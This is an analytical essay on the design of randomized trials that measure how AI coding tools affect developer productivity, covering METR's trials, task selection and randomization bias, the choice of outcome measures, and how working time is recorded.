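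So the pay cut probably changed the mix of tasks as well as shrinking the trial, because in this model lower pay first removes the tasks with the highest expected uplift. Better tools do the same at constant pay, because they lower $r$. Pay fell and tools improved between the two trials, so we can't separate their effects with these data. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks that higher expectations of AI mattered most and that the pay cut also contributed. A little evidence for this comes from before the cut. In a footnote on the first trial, Becker and colleagues mention a developer who, after earning $150 an hour, said they were unlikely to take part again because they didn't want to lose AI on half their work.

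The model leaves out how much people dislike working without AI. One new developer compared it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Even $150 may not be enough for someone who feels that way.

### Tasks that developers never submit

Holding back a task is easier than refusing to join, and developers can choose which tasks to hold back. One new developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, a time ratio of 0.1. The developer explained, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Randomization can't correct for the absence of such tasks, because they are missing from both conditions. The trial still correctly measures the effect of AI on the submitted tasks, but developers expect AI to help less with those tasks than with the ones they hold back.

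When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. This is a share of developers, so it doesn't show what share of tasks was missing. Each of those developers may have held back one task or dozens. If 40% of developers hold back a quarter of their tasks, for example, and everyone starts with the same number, 10% of tasks are missing. METR judges that selection affects a minority of developers and a minority of tasks.

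The share of tasks held back can understate the problem, though, because developers have the most reason to hold back long ones. Suppose developers have 100 tasks. They submit 90 that would take two hours each without AI, and hold back ten that would take 4.5 hours each. The missing tasks are 10% of the total but account for 45 of the 225 hours, or 20%. Suppose also that AI cuts the time by 5% on the submitted tasks and by 50% on the others. With AI, the submitted tasks would take 171 hours and the others 22.5, so the total would fall from 225 hours to 193.5, a saving of 14%. The trial would measure only the 5% saving on the submitted tasks.

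In general, if the missing tasks make up a share $h$ of the hours that all the work would take without AI,

$$\text{overall ratio} = (1-h)\times\text{ratio on submitted tasks} + h\times\text{ratio on missing tasks}$$

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. The weights have to be hours without AI because those hours are the denominator of the time ratio. Weighting every task equally would give about 0.91 and understate the saving. A regression on the logarithm of time, like METR's, also gives a short task as much influence as a long one. If the developers in the example had submitted all 100 tasks, the saving estimated by such a regression would have been about 11%.

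The first trial's tasks were also unrepresentative in size and type. Becker and colleagues asked developers to split any task that would take more than two hours, and one developer described the tasks as the usual work "but sampled from the small end." Reviewing other people's code and discussing designs didn't count as tasks. Small, clearly specified tasks suit both AI and an expert working without it, so Becker and colleagues couldn't determine which way this moved the result.

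### Tasks that developers leave unfinished

Dropping a task after the coin flip causes a different problem, because it can make the two conditions unequal. Suppose each condition contains eight tasks that take an hour by hand and two that take six hours, and AI cuts the time of every task by 20%. The AI-allowed tasks average 1.6 hours and the AI-disallowed ones 2.0, a ratio of 0.80. If a developer gives up on one of the six-hour tasks because it has to be done by hand, the nine remaining AI-disallowed tasks average 1.56 hours. The ratio rises to 1.03, so AI appears to slow the work by 3%.

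METR's regression protects against part of this because it compares tasks with similar forecasts. If the developer had forecast six hours for the abandoned task, the regression would largely adjust for its absence. But it can't adjust for the absence of a task that the developer expected to take one hour, that actually needed six, and that they would have finished with AI.

In the second trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the AI-disallowed condition, and one finished none of them. That developer's AI-allowed tasks can't be compared with AI-disallowed tasks completed by the same person. Unless the analysis adjusts for each developer's speed, those tasks bias the results in favor of AI if the developer is unusually fast and against it if the developer is unusually slow. METR considers unfinished tasks a smaller problem than refusals and withheld tasks.

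The first trial controlled this better. Developers committed to finishing every task, whether or not AI was allowed, and mostly did. Three developers left seven AI-disallowed tasks undone, and four left six AI-allowed ones. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks. Of these, eleven were too hard, five no longer mattered, and three had already been done by someone else. In total, about 13% of the tasks were left undone or dropped and so have no completion time.

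The 11 tasks dropped as too hard are the most worrying, since a task may be too hard only for someone without AI. Becker and colleagues asked the developers about the dropped tasks, reviewed the tasks by hand, and found no sign that the condition had influenced the decision to drop them. The completed tasks split unevenly, with 136 AI-allowed and 110 AI-disallowed, but fair coin flips would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in nine.

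Becker and colleagues also recalculated the slowdown for developers with better completion records:

| Developers included | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 19% |
| Those who finished every AI-disallowed task | 42% |
| Those who finished every AI-allowed task | 21% |
| Those who finished every task | 21% |

If abandoned AI-disallowed tasks had caused the slowdown, it should have been smaller among the 13 developers who abandoned none of them, but it doubled to 42%. That figure deserves little weight, because excluding the few of these 13 who left AI-allowed tasks unfinished brings it back to 21%. An estimate that changes so much with so few people can rule out only a gross distortion, although all three subsets show a slowdown.

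Another 27 tasks were finished but had not gone through code review when the trial ended, so the time for later corrections was unknown. Becker and colleagues used the average correction time for tasks in the same condition, which was 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 without. They also tried assuming an hour of corrections in one condition and none in the other, then swapped the two. Tasks with AI allowed were still slower, by 14% in one case and 23% in the other, so the missing times can't explain the slowdown.

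### Randomization bias

Economists met the same difficulty in trials of job training. *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited* (Heckman, 2020), an update of a 1992 paper, discusses *randomization bias*, which arises when random assignment changes who takes part. A trial may then give an accurate answer about people who differ from those who would normally use the programme. Heckman points out that the classic theory of randomized experiments comes from agriculture, but people, unlike plots of land, can anticipate the treatment and decline to take part.

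In Heckman's analysis, a change in who takes part doesn't change the average effect if the treatment helps everyone equally. The same is true if the effect varies but people don't decide whether to join based on how much they would gain, perhaps because they can't predict it. METR's second trial probably meets neither condition. AI helps with some tasks much more than others, and developers told METR that they chose tasks by how much they expected AI to help.

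Heckman's main evidence comes from an evaluation of a large American training programme in the late 1980s. More than 90% of the training centres the evaluators approached refused to join. Of 228 centres, 62% raised ethical or public relations concerns about random assignment, and 48% feared that creating a control group would make it harder to meet their recruitment goals. To get any centres to join, the evaluators increased compensation sevenfold. For some centres, they also reduced the chance that an applicant would be turned away, from one half to as little as one sixth.

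METR moved in the opposite direction on pay and kept the even odds of a task being AI-disallowed. Making such tasks rarer might have kept more developers in the trial, but it would have made the estimate less precise. With one task in six AI-disallowed instead of one in two, a trial needs 1.8 times as many tasks for the same standard error.

There is evidence from medicine that random assignment can make people more likely to refuse, and that those who refuse can differ from those who agree. Heckman cites a study of sick children in which 4% of parents refused a part without random assignment, while 34% of a subsample of the same parents refused a randomized part with equally unthreatening treatments. In a cirrhosis trial, patients who refused to take part died at a substantially higher rate than those randomly assigned to the control group, although both groups received the same care.

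Researchers can seldom measure how much such differences bias a result. Sianesi's *Dealing with randomisation bias in a social experiment* (2014) provided, to her knowledge, the first empirical evidence of randomization bias in a social experiment. The experiment tested a British programme that gave unemployed people advice and cash bonuses for staying in work. Some eligible people refused random assignment. Job advisers never told others about the trial, in some cases because the advisers earned credit for placing people in work and wanted to keep the easiest cases. As a result, the trial missed 23% of the eligible long-term unemployed and 30% of the eligible lone parents.

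Government records also covered the missing people, so Sianesi, in a 2012 draft, could estimate what the programme would have done for them by matching them with similar participants. Among the long-term unemployed, it would have raised the missing people's chance of finding work by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for participants. The trial therefore understated the programme's effect on employment for everyone eligible and overstated how much it would reduce their time on benefits. For lone parents, the effect on employment was about the same with or without the missing people. These estimates assume that the records capture every relevant difference between the groups, but they show that the direction of randomization bias depends on who does the selecting, why, and which outcome the trial measures.

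### Why assigning people moves the problem

In a trial that randomizes tasks, a developer can keep using AI on a particular task by not submitting it. Randomizing developers instead removes this incentive to withhold tasks, because those assigned to use AI can use it on any task, and the others are barred from using it even on tasks they don't report.

Assigning AI access by person reduces selection bias in the tasks only if participants list their tasks before they learn their group, or if the trial covers everything they do. Otherwise, people without AI may postpone their 20-hour tasks until the trial is over, while people with AI go ahead with theirs. Those tasks would then be missing from only one condition, which is worse than if they were missing from both.

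Randomizing by person instead of by task worsens the selection of people, because developers can't soften the terms by holding tasks back. In a task-level trial, a developer gives up AI on about half of the submitted tasks and can leave out those that would be most painful without it. In a person-level trial, the same developer has an even chance of losing AI for every task. That is a bigger gamble, even though the expected number of tasks without AI is the same. Harrison, Lau and Rutstrom (2009), in *Risk attitudes, randomization to treatment, and self-selection into experiments*, note that people differ in their taste for risk, so the gamble of random assignment can affect who volunteers. A guaranteed fee can also affect who volunteers.

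People can also quit after learning which group they are in. The developer who values an hour at $120 and expects AI to halve the time would gain by joining at $50 an hour in the hope of being assigned AI, and would gain by leaving if assigned to work without it. The trial would then lose its most enthusiastic AI users from the group without AI but keep them in the group with it. If those people are also faster workers, the trial would overestimate how much time AI saves. The METR pilot that gave everyone one of two AI models avoids this reason to quit, since nobody has to work without AI.

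### Is METR's estimate a lower bound?

METR thinks its second trial probably gives a lower bound on how much AI helps the developers who took part, because they held back tasks where they expected AI to help a lot. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI does tend to help more on the tasks where developers expect it to.

The first trial gives some reason to doubt METR's argument, since its developers expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. It doesn't refute the argument, because people can be far too optimistic about every task and still know which ones suit AI best. A 2026 reanalysis of the second trial's published data offers a weak check. AI reduced the time spent by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This difference fits METR's argument, but it has no confidence interval, and the analyst chose the one-hour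 threshold partly because it produced a larger difference.

The same reanalysis estimates that the saving would be about 20% if the missing developers and tasks were included. It assumes that half of all developers and half of all tasks are missing, that the saving is seven percentage points larger on missing tasks than on submitted ones (the gap between 12% and 5%), and that missing developers gain as much as the one AI helped most among the 57, whose estimated saving was 25%. The saving in the whole sample was 6%, so developers in the trial would save 13% on missing tasks and 9.5% on average across both kinds of task. Developers outside the trial would save 25% on tasks like those submitted and 32% on missing ones, which averages 28.5%. The average for the two groups is 19%, close to the published figure.

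The analyst presents this as a rough calculation that deliberately leans towards large savings. The assumption that half of the tasks are missing seems to come from the survey figure of 30% to 50%, which is a share of developers, not tasks. If only a fifth of tasks and a fifth of developers are missing, the same method gives a saving of 11%. But the method could also underestimate the saving, because it can't account for tasks with a time ratio of 0.1 that developers kept out of the sample.

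Varying the unknowns is more transparent. The next table starts from a 6% saving on submitted tasks and uses the formula for missing tasks to show the saving on all of the developers' work.

| Share of hours missing | Missing tasks have ratio 1.1 | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 3% | 9% | 15% | 23% |
| 40% | 0% | 12% | 24% | 40% |

The first column of results covers the case where AI slows down the tasks that developers hold back, contrary to what they expect. METR's estimate would then be too high. This seems unlikely for late 2025, especially for tasks that a developer expects an agent to finish in a tenth of the time, but the trial can't exclude it.

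There are other reasons to call the estimate "probably too low" rather than a "lower bound". Even if selection pushes the estimate down, chance may have pushed it up, and the intervals for both groups include a slowdown of up to 9%. Some developers reported that the quality of their work differed between conditions, and if the work was worse when AI was allowed, part of the time saved was not a real gain. Lower pay may also have attracted people with less experience or less demand for their time. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly found larger gains for less experienced workers. If that pattern held here, the trial would overstate the benefit to top experts. Developers who ran agents while doing other work also had trouble reporting their time, which could bias the result either way.

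The error is still more likely to run in the direction METR suggests, because developers said they held tasks back when they expected high uplift from AI. Its size is much harder to judge and depends heavily on a few very long tasks. Suppose developers submit 90 two-hour tasks with a 6% saving and hold back just ten that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Those ten tasks contain 53% of the hours, and the saving across all 100 tasks is 50%. But without AI, many developers would leave such a long task undone. In that case, AI has let them do in two hours a piece of work they didn't consider worth 20, which is not the same as saving them 18 hours.

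## Which tasks should participants do, and when is a task finished?

If researchers give everyone in a trial the same fixed task, participants can't hold tasks back or decide the mix, and differences between tasks add no noise. But a small, self-contained task can make AI look much more helpful than it is in people's own work.

### A web server with twelve tests

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known trial of this kind, run in May and June 2022. The researchers recruited 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and randomly assigned 45 of them to use GitHub Copilot. Everyone had to write a "toy HTTP server" in JavaScript. HTTP is the set of rules browsers use to request web pages. The program didn't need to use a network; it received a request as text and returned the right response, such as the contents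 of a file, or the error code 404 if the file didn't exist. Participants could see 12 automatic tests but not change them. The clock started when a participant's copy of the project appeared and stopped at the first upload that passed all 12.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. They averaged 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8% (95% interval 21% to 89%). The four slowest people, who each took more than 300 minutes, were all working without Copilot, but the result holds if the analysis excludes them. Both groups estimated, on average, that Copilot raises productivity on this task by 35%. The people without Copilot based their estimates on a one-minute video.

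Peng and colleagues' task suited Copilot unusually well. Nobody had to understand an existing codebase, find out what a client wanted, or review or maintain the result. A comment in one of the project's source files contained the full specification, and Copilot bases its suggestions on surrounding code, so participants could get relevant suggestions without explaining the task. The model had also probably seen many similar servers in training, an objection Becker and colleagues raised. Peng and colleagues paid $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so participants had good reason to stop as soon as the tests passed. They chose a standardized task because it allows precise measurement, but they warn that the benefit may vary across tasks and that they did not examine code quality.

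Google's engineers started from ten existing files, and Paradis and colleagues estimated a much smaller time saving of about 21%. This fits the idea that AI helps less when engineers have to understand existing code, but the tools and participants also differed.

A single fixed task also limits what the confidence interval covers. The interval of 21% to 89% describes how the time saved on this web server might vary with other programmers, but not with other tasks. Suppose AI's effect on log time varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4. A trial with one randomly chosen task and unlimited participants would still leave the average effect uncertain by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction, so a measured time ratio of 0.44 would fit an average ratio anywhere from 0.20 to 0.96. With ten tasks, the factor falls to about 1.3.

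Even this is optimistic, because researchers don't choose tasks at random. They look for tasks that fit into an afternoon, need no background and have answers a computer can check. A fixed task is more useful for comparing one tool with another, as METR did with two AI models, because both tools are tested on the same task.

### Real issues from a list

METR's first trial used the developers' own work. Becker and colleagues asked each developer to list at least ten *issues* (bug reports and feature requests used to organise software projects), totalling 20 to 40 hours of work. Each entry had a short description and a label such as "bug fix" or "refactor" (reorganising code without changing what it does). The researchers asked for issues that would take less than four hours each, and ideally no more than two.

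Unlike the web server, these tasks were real work that the developers wanted done in their projects, and other maintainers usually reviewed the changes. But the trial's rules still shaped the sample. About half of the issues had no formal entry in the project's own records, and developers tracked them separately for the trial, which may have encouraged neat, self-contained pieces of work. Splitting a large job into two-hour parts also meant that developers did some of the planning before the clock started. The trial left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, so the 19% slowdown applies to resolving issues, not to all of a maintainer's work.

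The choice of tasks could have changed the sign of the result. AI did not slow developers down on the issues where they forecast savings of at least 33%, which made up roughly a third of the total. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving rose. Developers were wrong about the average effect but seem to have had some idea of which tasks suited AI. This supports METR's view that withheld tasks lowered the estimate in its second trial.

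### Familiar work

The developers' deep knowledge of their projects is one likely reason for the slowdown. Before the coin flip, they rated their experience with each type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5 than on other tasks, and also more on tasks for which they expected to need little documentation or searching.

A hypothetical pair of tasks shows why this might happen. An unfamiliar task takes 120 minutes by hand, including 60 minutes of looking things up. AI cuts the looking up to 15 minutes but adds 20 minutes of writing prompts and checking answers, for a total of 95 minutes and a ratio of 0.79. A familiar task takes 60 minutes by hand, including five minutes of looking things up. AI cuts the looking up to one minute but adds the same 20 minutes, for a total of 76 minutes and a ratio of 1.27. AI reduces the time spent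 looking things up by a similar proportion in both tasks, but the expert spends little time on it in the familiar one.

The developers' comments fit this account. One, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in version control) for the first time, thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said that in a specialized part of the code that he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me." Developers also knew things that nobody had written down, such as that an odd-looking line had to stay for older data to work.

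Becker and colleagues call their evidence on familiarity moderate, but it may be slightly weaker than that. They collected familiarity ratings only for the second half of the issues, or about 120 tasks. If those tasks were as noisy as the rest, the time ratio on familiar tasks would have to be about 1.55 times the ratio on unfamiliar ones before the difference could be distinguished from chance. Familiarity was also not randomly assigned. The code a developer knows best may be the oldest and most intricate part of the project, where AI might struggle no matter who used it.

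Still, the explanation fits both the Google and the METR results, so it deserves some weight. A trial should record participants' familiarity with the project before assignment, because the savings of people new to a project may not carry over to a company whose engineers mostly maintain their own code. More recent agents can search a large codebase on their own, which may have narrowed the gap since early 2025.

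### Why the outcome must be fixed before assignment

METR had developers define their tasks before randomization so that AI could affect how long the work took but not what counted as a task. Cui, Demirer and colleagues, who analysed the three company experiments, counted pull requests instead of predefined tasks, and the developers decided what went into each pull request after they knew whether they had Copilot.

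Suppose a feature takes a developer ten hours with or without AI. Without AI, the developer submits one pull request with 400 lines of code. With AI, the developer submits three, with 600 lines in total. Pull requests have tripled and lines of code have risen by half, but the developer has built the same feature in the same time. The pull request count can also understate output. An agent might combine three small fixes in a single pull request, which would cut the count by two thirds. If the developer lists the feature as one task before starting, it counts as one task either way, and only the hours can change.

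Lines of code are an especially poor measure. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), 39 developers with AI and 37 without it added the same feature to the same small Java application. The typical AI user added fewer lines than the typical developer without AI, with medians of 123 and 166. Yet the AI users' average was about three times as high, at 643 lines against 216, because four of them each added more than 2,000. One of the four added 10,788 lines, of which about 90% were comments, tests and a large styling library, and none provided a feature beyond the one everybody had to build.

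A task list fixed in advance omits the extra work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. A count of everything a developer produces includes that work but doesn't show whether it was worth doing. The fixed list is clearly better for measuring whether AI makes a given piece of work faster. A company that wants to know whether its developers get more done overall with AI also needs a measure of total output, preferably one that developers can't inflate by accident.

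### How much work is in one issue?

Even when issues are listed in advance, the amount of work developers do on each one can vary. For example, "Improve the error messages" can mean changing two sentences or rewriting a whole module. If developers do more on each issue when they have AI, they may take longer and still be more productive.

Becker and colleagues checked this by comparing the lines of code developers added with the hours they had forecast the issue would take without AI. Developers added 47% more lines per forecast hour when AI was allowed. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time ($p = 0.16$), so the trial can't establish that AI caused an increase.

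The amount of useful work probably grew much less than the line count, since AI often writes longer code to do the same thing and some files come from automatic generators. If all of those extra lines were useful work, however, the main result would reverse. Developers would have done 1.47 times as much work in 1.19 times the time, a saving of 19% for the same amount of work (1.19/1.47 = 0.81). An increase in useful work of only 19% would cancel the slowdown.

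After the trial, Becker and colleagues asked developers whether their AI-allowed issues had grown in scope. Those who said yes had been slowed down less than those who said no, the opposite of what one would expect if scope growth caused the slowdown. One developer said that he always knew what change he wanted, so "the scope is not variable." Another admitted to making tedious improvements that he might have skipped without AI. These recollections from 16 people don't settle whether scope growth contributed to the slowdown. The evidence would have been stronger if developers had written down what a finished solution must include before random assignment.

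### Where the clock stops

The definition of "finished" can affect a trial's result as much as the choice of task. For example, a change might take 100 minutes by hand to pass its tests, and another 20 minutes to tidy up until a colleague accepts it. With AI, each step might take 50 minutes. The ratio of time with AI to time without it is then 0.50 if the task ends when the tests pass, but 100/120, or 0.83, if it ends when the colleague accepts the change.

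Peng and colleagues counted a task as finished when the code passed the tests. In METR's trial, by Becker and colleagues, developers recorded their time until the change was ready to merge into the project, including any corrections after review. The projects had high standards, and every developer reported submitting only high-quality work. Becker and colleagues avoided paying a bonus for each finished issue, because this could have led developers to split up their issues or lower their standards.

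Participants spent 15 minutes on corrections after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was not, but this difference could be due to chance. Even if it were real, six minutes would account for less than a third of the slowdown, which is roughly 20 minutes on a two-hour task. Becker and colleagues also looked at the submitted changes and saw no obvious difference in quality. But their measure includes only the participants' time, so it leaves out any extra time reviewers spent on AI-assisted changes.

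Participants also do very different amounts of work when it is unclear what counts as finished. Borg and colleagues deliberately didn't tell participants how far to improve the code around their new feature, and in 21 comments participants mentioned being unsure when a solution was good enough. One participant spent about 13 hours on the work, much of it on improvements that the task didn't require. Another thought the necessary code changes had taken less than five minutes. Random assignment stops such differences in taste from consistently helping one group, but they still add a lot of noise.

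### What the next developer inherits

Code that passes review may still be harder to change later. Borg and colleagues tested whether AI assistance affects how easily other developers can change code, in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java application with or without AI. In the second, new participants added another feature to the resulting code without AI.

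Only the second phase was randomized. In the first, Borg and colleagues gave AI to people who already used it regularly and liked it, partly so that participants would stick to the rules. The AI users' median time was 30.7% shorter, but people who choose AI may differ from those who don't, and the AI group included more beginners in Java, so this figure is weaker evidence about speed than the results of Peng's or Google's trial.

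In the second phase, the trial randomly assigned participants code written with or without AI. The median time to add the next feature was 136 minutes for AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for code written without AI ($p = 0.56$). The interval around this 37-minute difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. Code quality after the second phase was almost identical, at 8.49 and 8.44 on an automatic ten-point scale, and the tests covered a median of 70% of the code in both groups.

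Borg and colleagues found no sign that AI-assisted code was harder to work with, but their experiment could easily have missed a moderate problem. They calculate that it had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Only 75 of the 225 people set aside for the second phase submitted a valid solution. If people who received confusing code were more likely to give up, the comparison would leave out the worst cases.

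The experiment also covered only one further change to a small application, using code from late 2024, before agents were common. Damage to a codebase might appear only after many changes. Borg and colleagues cite a later study of 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, which found faster development but also more complex code and more warnings from automatic checks. The projects were not randomly assigned to adopt Cursor, so that study can't isolate the tool's effect as cleanly, but it covers gradual changes that a single follow-up task would miss.

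### From code to released software

Writing good, maintainable code is only one step towards software that people use. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the economist Mert Demirer says he hears that developers can do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day." But his research finds that most of this gain disappears before the software is released.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It followed three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own. The next table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted all three.

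| Measure of output | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

A researcher could therefore report an increase of 30% or of more than 1,600% for the same developers, depending on what they counted. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. AI produces code quickly, but people still have to review it, decide what to include and prepare the release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of a stage is

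$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the output of the previous stage and $H$ is human effort. Doubling $X$ while $H$ stays the same raises $Y$ by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of $X$ would raise it by only 26%.

This was not a randomized trial, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They also applied the method to coding tools without AI, to check that it didn't produce gains where none should exist. Their data cover mostly public projects and leave out software that companies build for internal use. Releases are also a crude measure, since one release can contain a single fix or a year of improvements.

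The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 across four app marketplaces, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

This is consistent with large time savings on individual tasks in a trial. But a time ratio of 0.5 for writing code is no reason to expect twice as much finished software, at least until review and release also speed up.

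### 187 measures of productivity

Researchers have not settled on a common outcome. Wittig and Mailach counted 187 markers in 45 papers. Many of those papers were surveys, so the count overstates the disagreement among trials. But the 27 papers that explicitly set out to study productivity still used 91 different markers.

Even "time to complete a task" has no standard meaning. Some researchers measured it directly, while others asked participants to estimate it or to say how strongly they agreed that AI made them faster. Wittig and Mailach conclude that readers can usually compare such results only by whether time went up or down, not by how much. The choice of measure also affects how good AI looks. About 71% of the results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures.

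The trials with objective measures also stop at different points:

| Study | Outcome | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Time until 12 visible tests pass | Code quality, review and later corrections |
| Paradis and colleagues | Time until all tests pass | Review and later corrections |
| Becker and colleagues | Author's time until the change is ready to merge | Reviewers' time and later maintenance |
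| Borg and colleagues, second phase | Time to extend someone else's code | Effects that build up over many changes |
| Cui and colleagues | Pull requests per week | The size and value of each request |

The first three results use two different endpoints, because Peng's and Google's trials stopped timing when the tests passed, while METR's continued until the change was ready to merge. Future trials could avoid this mismatch with little extra effort by recording when each task's tests first pass, when the developer asks for a review, and when the project accepts the change. Researchers could then compare each result with earlier trials that stopped at the same point, and the gaps between the times would show how much of the time AI saves early on is later spent on corrections.

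## How should working time be measured?

In METR's first trial, the developers reported how long they worked on each task. The same developers were badly wrong about how much time AI saved them, but it is much easier to report how long a task took than to judge how long it would have taken without AI.

### Reported time held up

Becker and colleagues told developers to count only the time they spent actively working. A developer who spent 2.5 hours on an issue over the course of a week reported 2.5 hours. If a reviewer then took three days to reply and the corrections took 20 minutes, the developer added only the 20 minutes.

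The developers also recorded their screens, which provided a second measure of working time. On the same subset of tasks, the slowdown was 24% by reported time and 25% by recording length.

Some of this agreement may result from how tasks were filtered. When Becker and colleagues analysed what developers did on screen, they discarded tasks where the reported and recorded times differed by more than 20%. If they did the same here, no single task could show a large disagreement. But a smaller, consistent bias could still have passed the filter. If developers had reported 15% too little time on every AI-allowed task and 15% too much on every other task, no task would have been discarded, yet the time ratio from the reports would have been about a quarter lower than the ratio from the recordings. The actual ratios differ by less than 1%.

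Individual reports can be quite inaccurate without changing the result much. If everyone forgets a tenth of their time in both conditions, the ratio between conditions stays the same. Random errors add a little noise. In the earlier example, the times for one person's tasks had a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale. Reporting errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 20%, would raise this to 0.73 and widen the confidence interval by 4%.

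Errors in measuring working time can bias a trial's comparison if they differ between conditions. AI could easily cause such errors, because developers may not count time spent watching an agent as work. In early 2025, developers spent little time this way.

### Estimated speed-up did not

At the end of the trial, Becker and colleagues asked each developer for a single number describing how AI had changed the time their tasks took. An answer of 2 meant that AI had made them twice as fast, and 0.5 meant half as fast. On average, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, close to the 24% they had forecast, but it had increased their time by 19%. So if a task took 119 minutes with AI, the typical developer would have believed that it needed about 149 minutes without AI, whereas the trial's estimate is about 100 minutes.

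The developers had done nearly half of their tasks without AI and had recorded all their times, but one person's records are too noisy to do much to correct a mistaken belief about AI's effect. With 15 tasks, as calculated earlier, the standard error of a developer's own effect is about 0.36 on the log scale. The gap between the believed ratio of 0.80 and the measured ratio of 1.19 is 0.40 on the same scale, so even a developer who carefully compared their own times could hardly have told the two apart.

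Developers may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. One told Becker and colleagues that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Less tiring work is a benefit that a time ratio doesn't measure.

People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. In the web-server trial by Peng and colleagues, participants estimated the gain at 35%, when their output per hour had more than doubled. The error depends on the task, the tool and what people have heard about the tool, so researchers can't correct a survey by subtracting the roughly 40 percentage points by which METR's developers overestimated their gain.

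### What developers did on screen

To find out where the extra time went, Becker and colleagues also had people label 128 recordings, which contained 143 hours of video, 29% of all the hours worked in the trial. The labellers had to know how to program and to have used Cursor's agent. They watched each video, usually sped up, noted when the developer changed activity, and gave each stretch one of 27 labels, such as "reading code", "writing prompt" or "waiting on generation". The labels were accurate to about ten seconds. METR planned to check one submission in ten and offered a $250 bonus for accurate timing.

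Becker and colleagues then dropped tasks where a developer had used AI against the rules, where more than 10% of the recording was broken, or where the recorded and reported times disagreed by more than 20%. This left 74 recordings, 44 from AI-allowed tasks and 30 from AI-disallowed ones, with 84 hours of video in total.

Losing two fifths of the material matters because the lost recordings may differ from the rest. If a developer started an agent and went to lunch with the recording running, the recording would be much longer than the reported time. The 20% rule would remove that task, and with it some of the longest waits. The rule about forbidden AI use could remove tasks only from the AI-disallowed condition, so the remaining tasks in the two conditions may no longer be comparable.

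Short tasks are also overrepresented among the labelled recordings. Labelling began early in the trial, and the labellers started with the shortest recordings to get through as many as possible. The labelled recordings averaged about 67 minutes, while the trial's tasks averaged two hours. Developers often didn't record small corrections after a review, which shortened some recordings further.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a somewhat larger share idle. They spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also spent time writing prompts.

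If waiting took up 4% of the time on all AI-allowed tasks, removing it would lower the time ratio from 1.19 to 1.14, so faster models alone would not have turned the slowdown into a saving. Also removing the 9% spent reviewing and cleaning AI's output would bring the ratio to about 1.04. Together, these activities took enough time to cancel a moderate saving elsewhere. This doesn't prove that checking AI's output caused most of the slowdown, because AI also changed how long the other activities took.

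The boundaries between labels make some of these figures uncertain. One developer said he "spends time on Twitter" while the AI generates code, and a labeller could reasonably count that as either idling or waiting. Editing AI-written code also counts as cleaning rather than writing code, so part of the fall in coding time comes from this change of category.

The share of time spent on an activity can also mislead. If a developer writes code for 50 of 100 minutes without AI and 50 of 119 minutes with it, the share falls from 50% to 42%, although AI has saved no coding time. Trials should therefore report minutes as well as percentages, as Becker and colleagues did.

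### When an agent works alone

In early 2025, one developer in METR's trial said he never waited more than about 20 seconds for AI. A current agent can work alone for an hour or more, so there are now at least two reasonable ways to measure how long a task took. *Wall-clock time* is the total time from the start of the task to its end. *Active human time* is the time a person spends attending to it.

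Suppose a task would take a developer 40 minutes by hand. With an AI agent, it takes 60 minutes from start to finish, including 15 minutes that the developer spends writing the instructions and checking the result.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Time ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.50 | How soon is this task finished? |
| Active human time | 40 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.38 | How much of the developer's attention does it need? |

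The task takes 50% longer by wall-clock time but about 62% less active human time. Wall-clock time matters more if a website is down and customers are waiting, or if the next experiment can't start until the code is ready. Active human time is more useful to a manager who wants to know how much work a team can get through.

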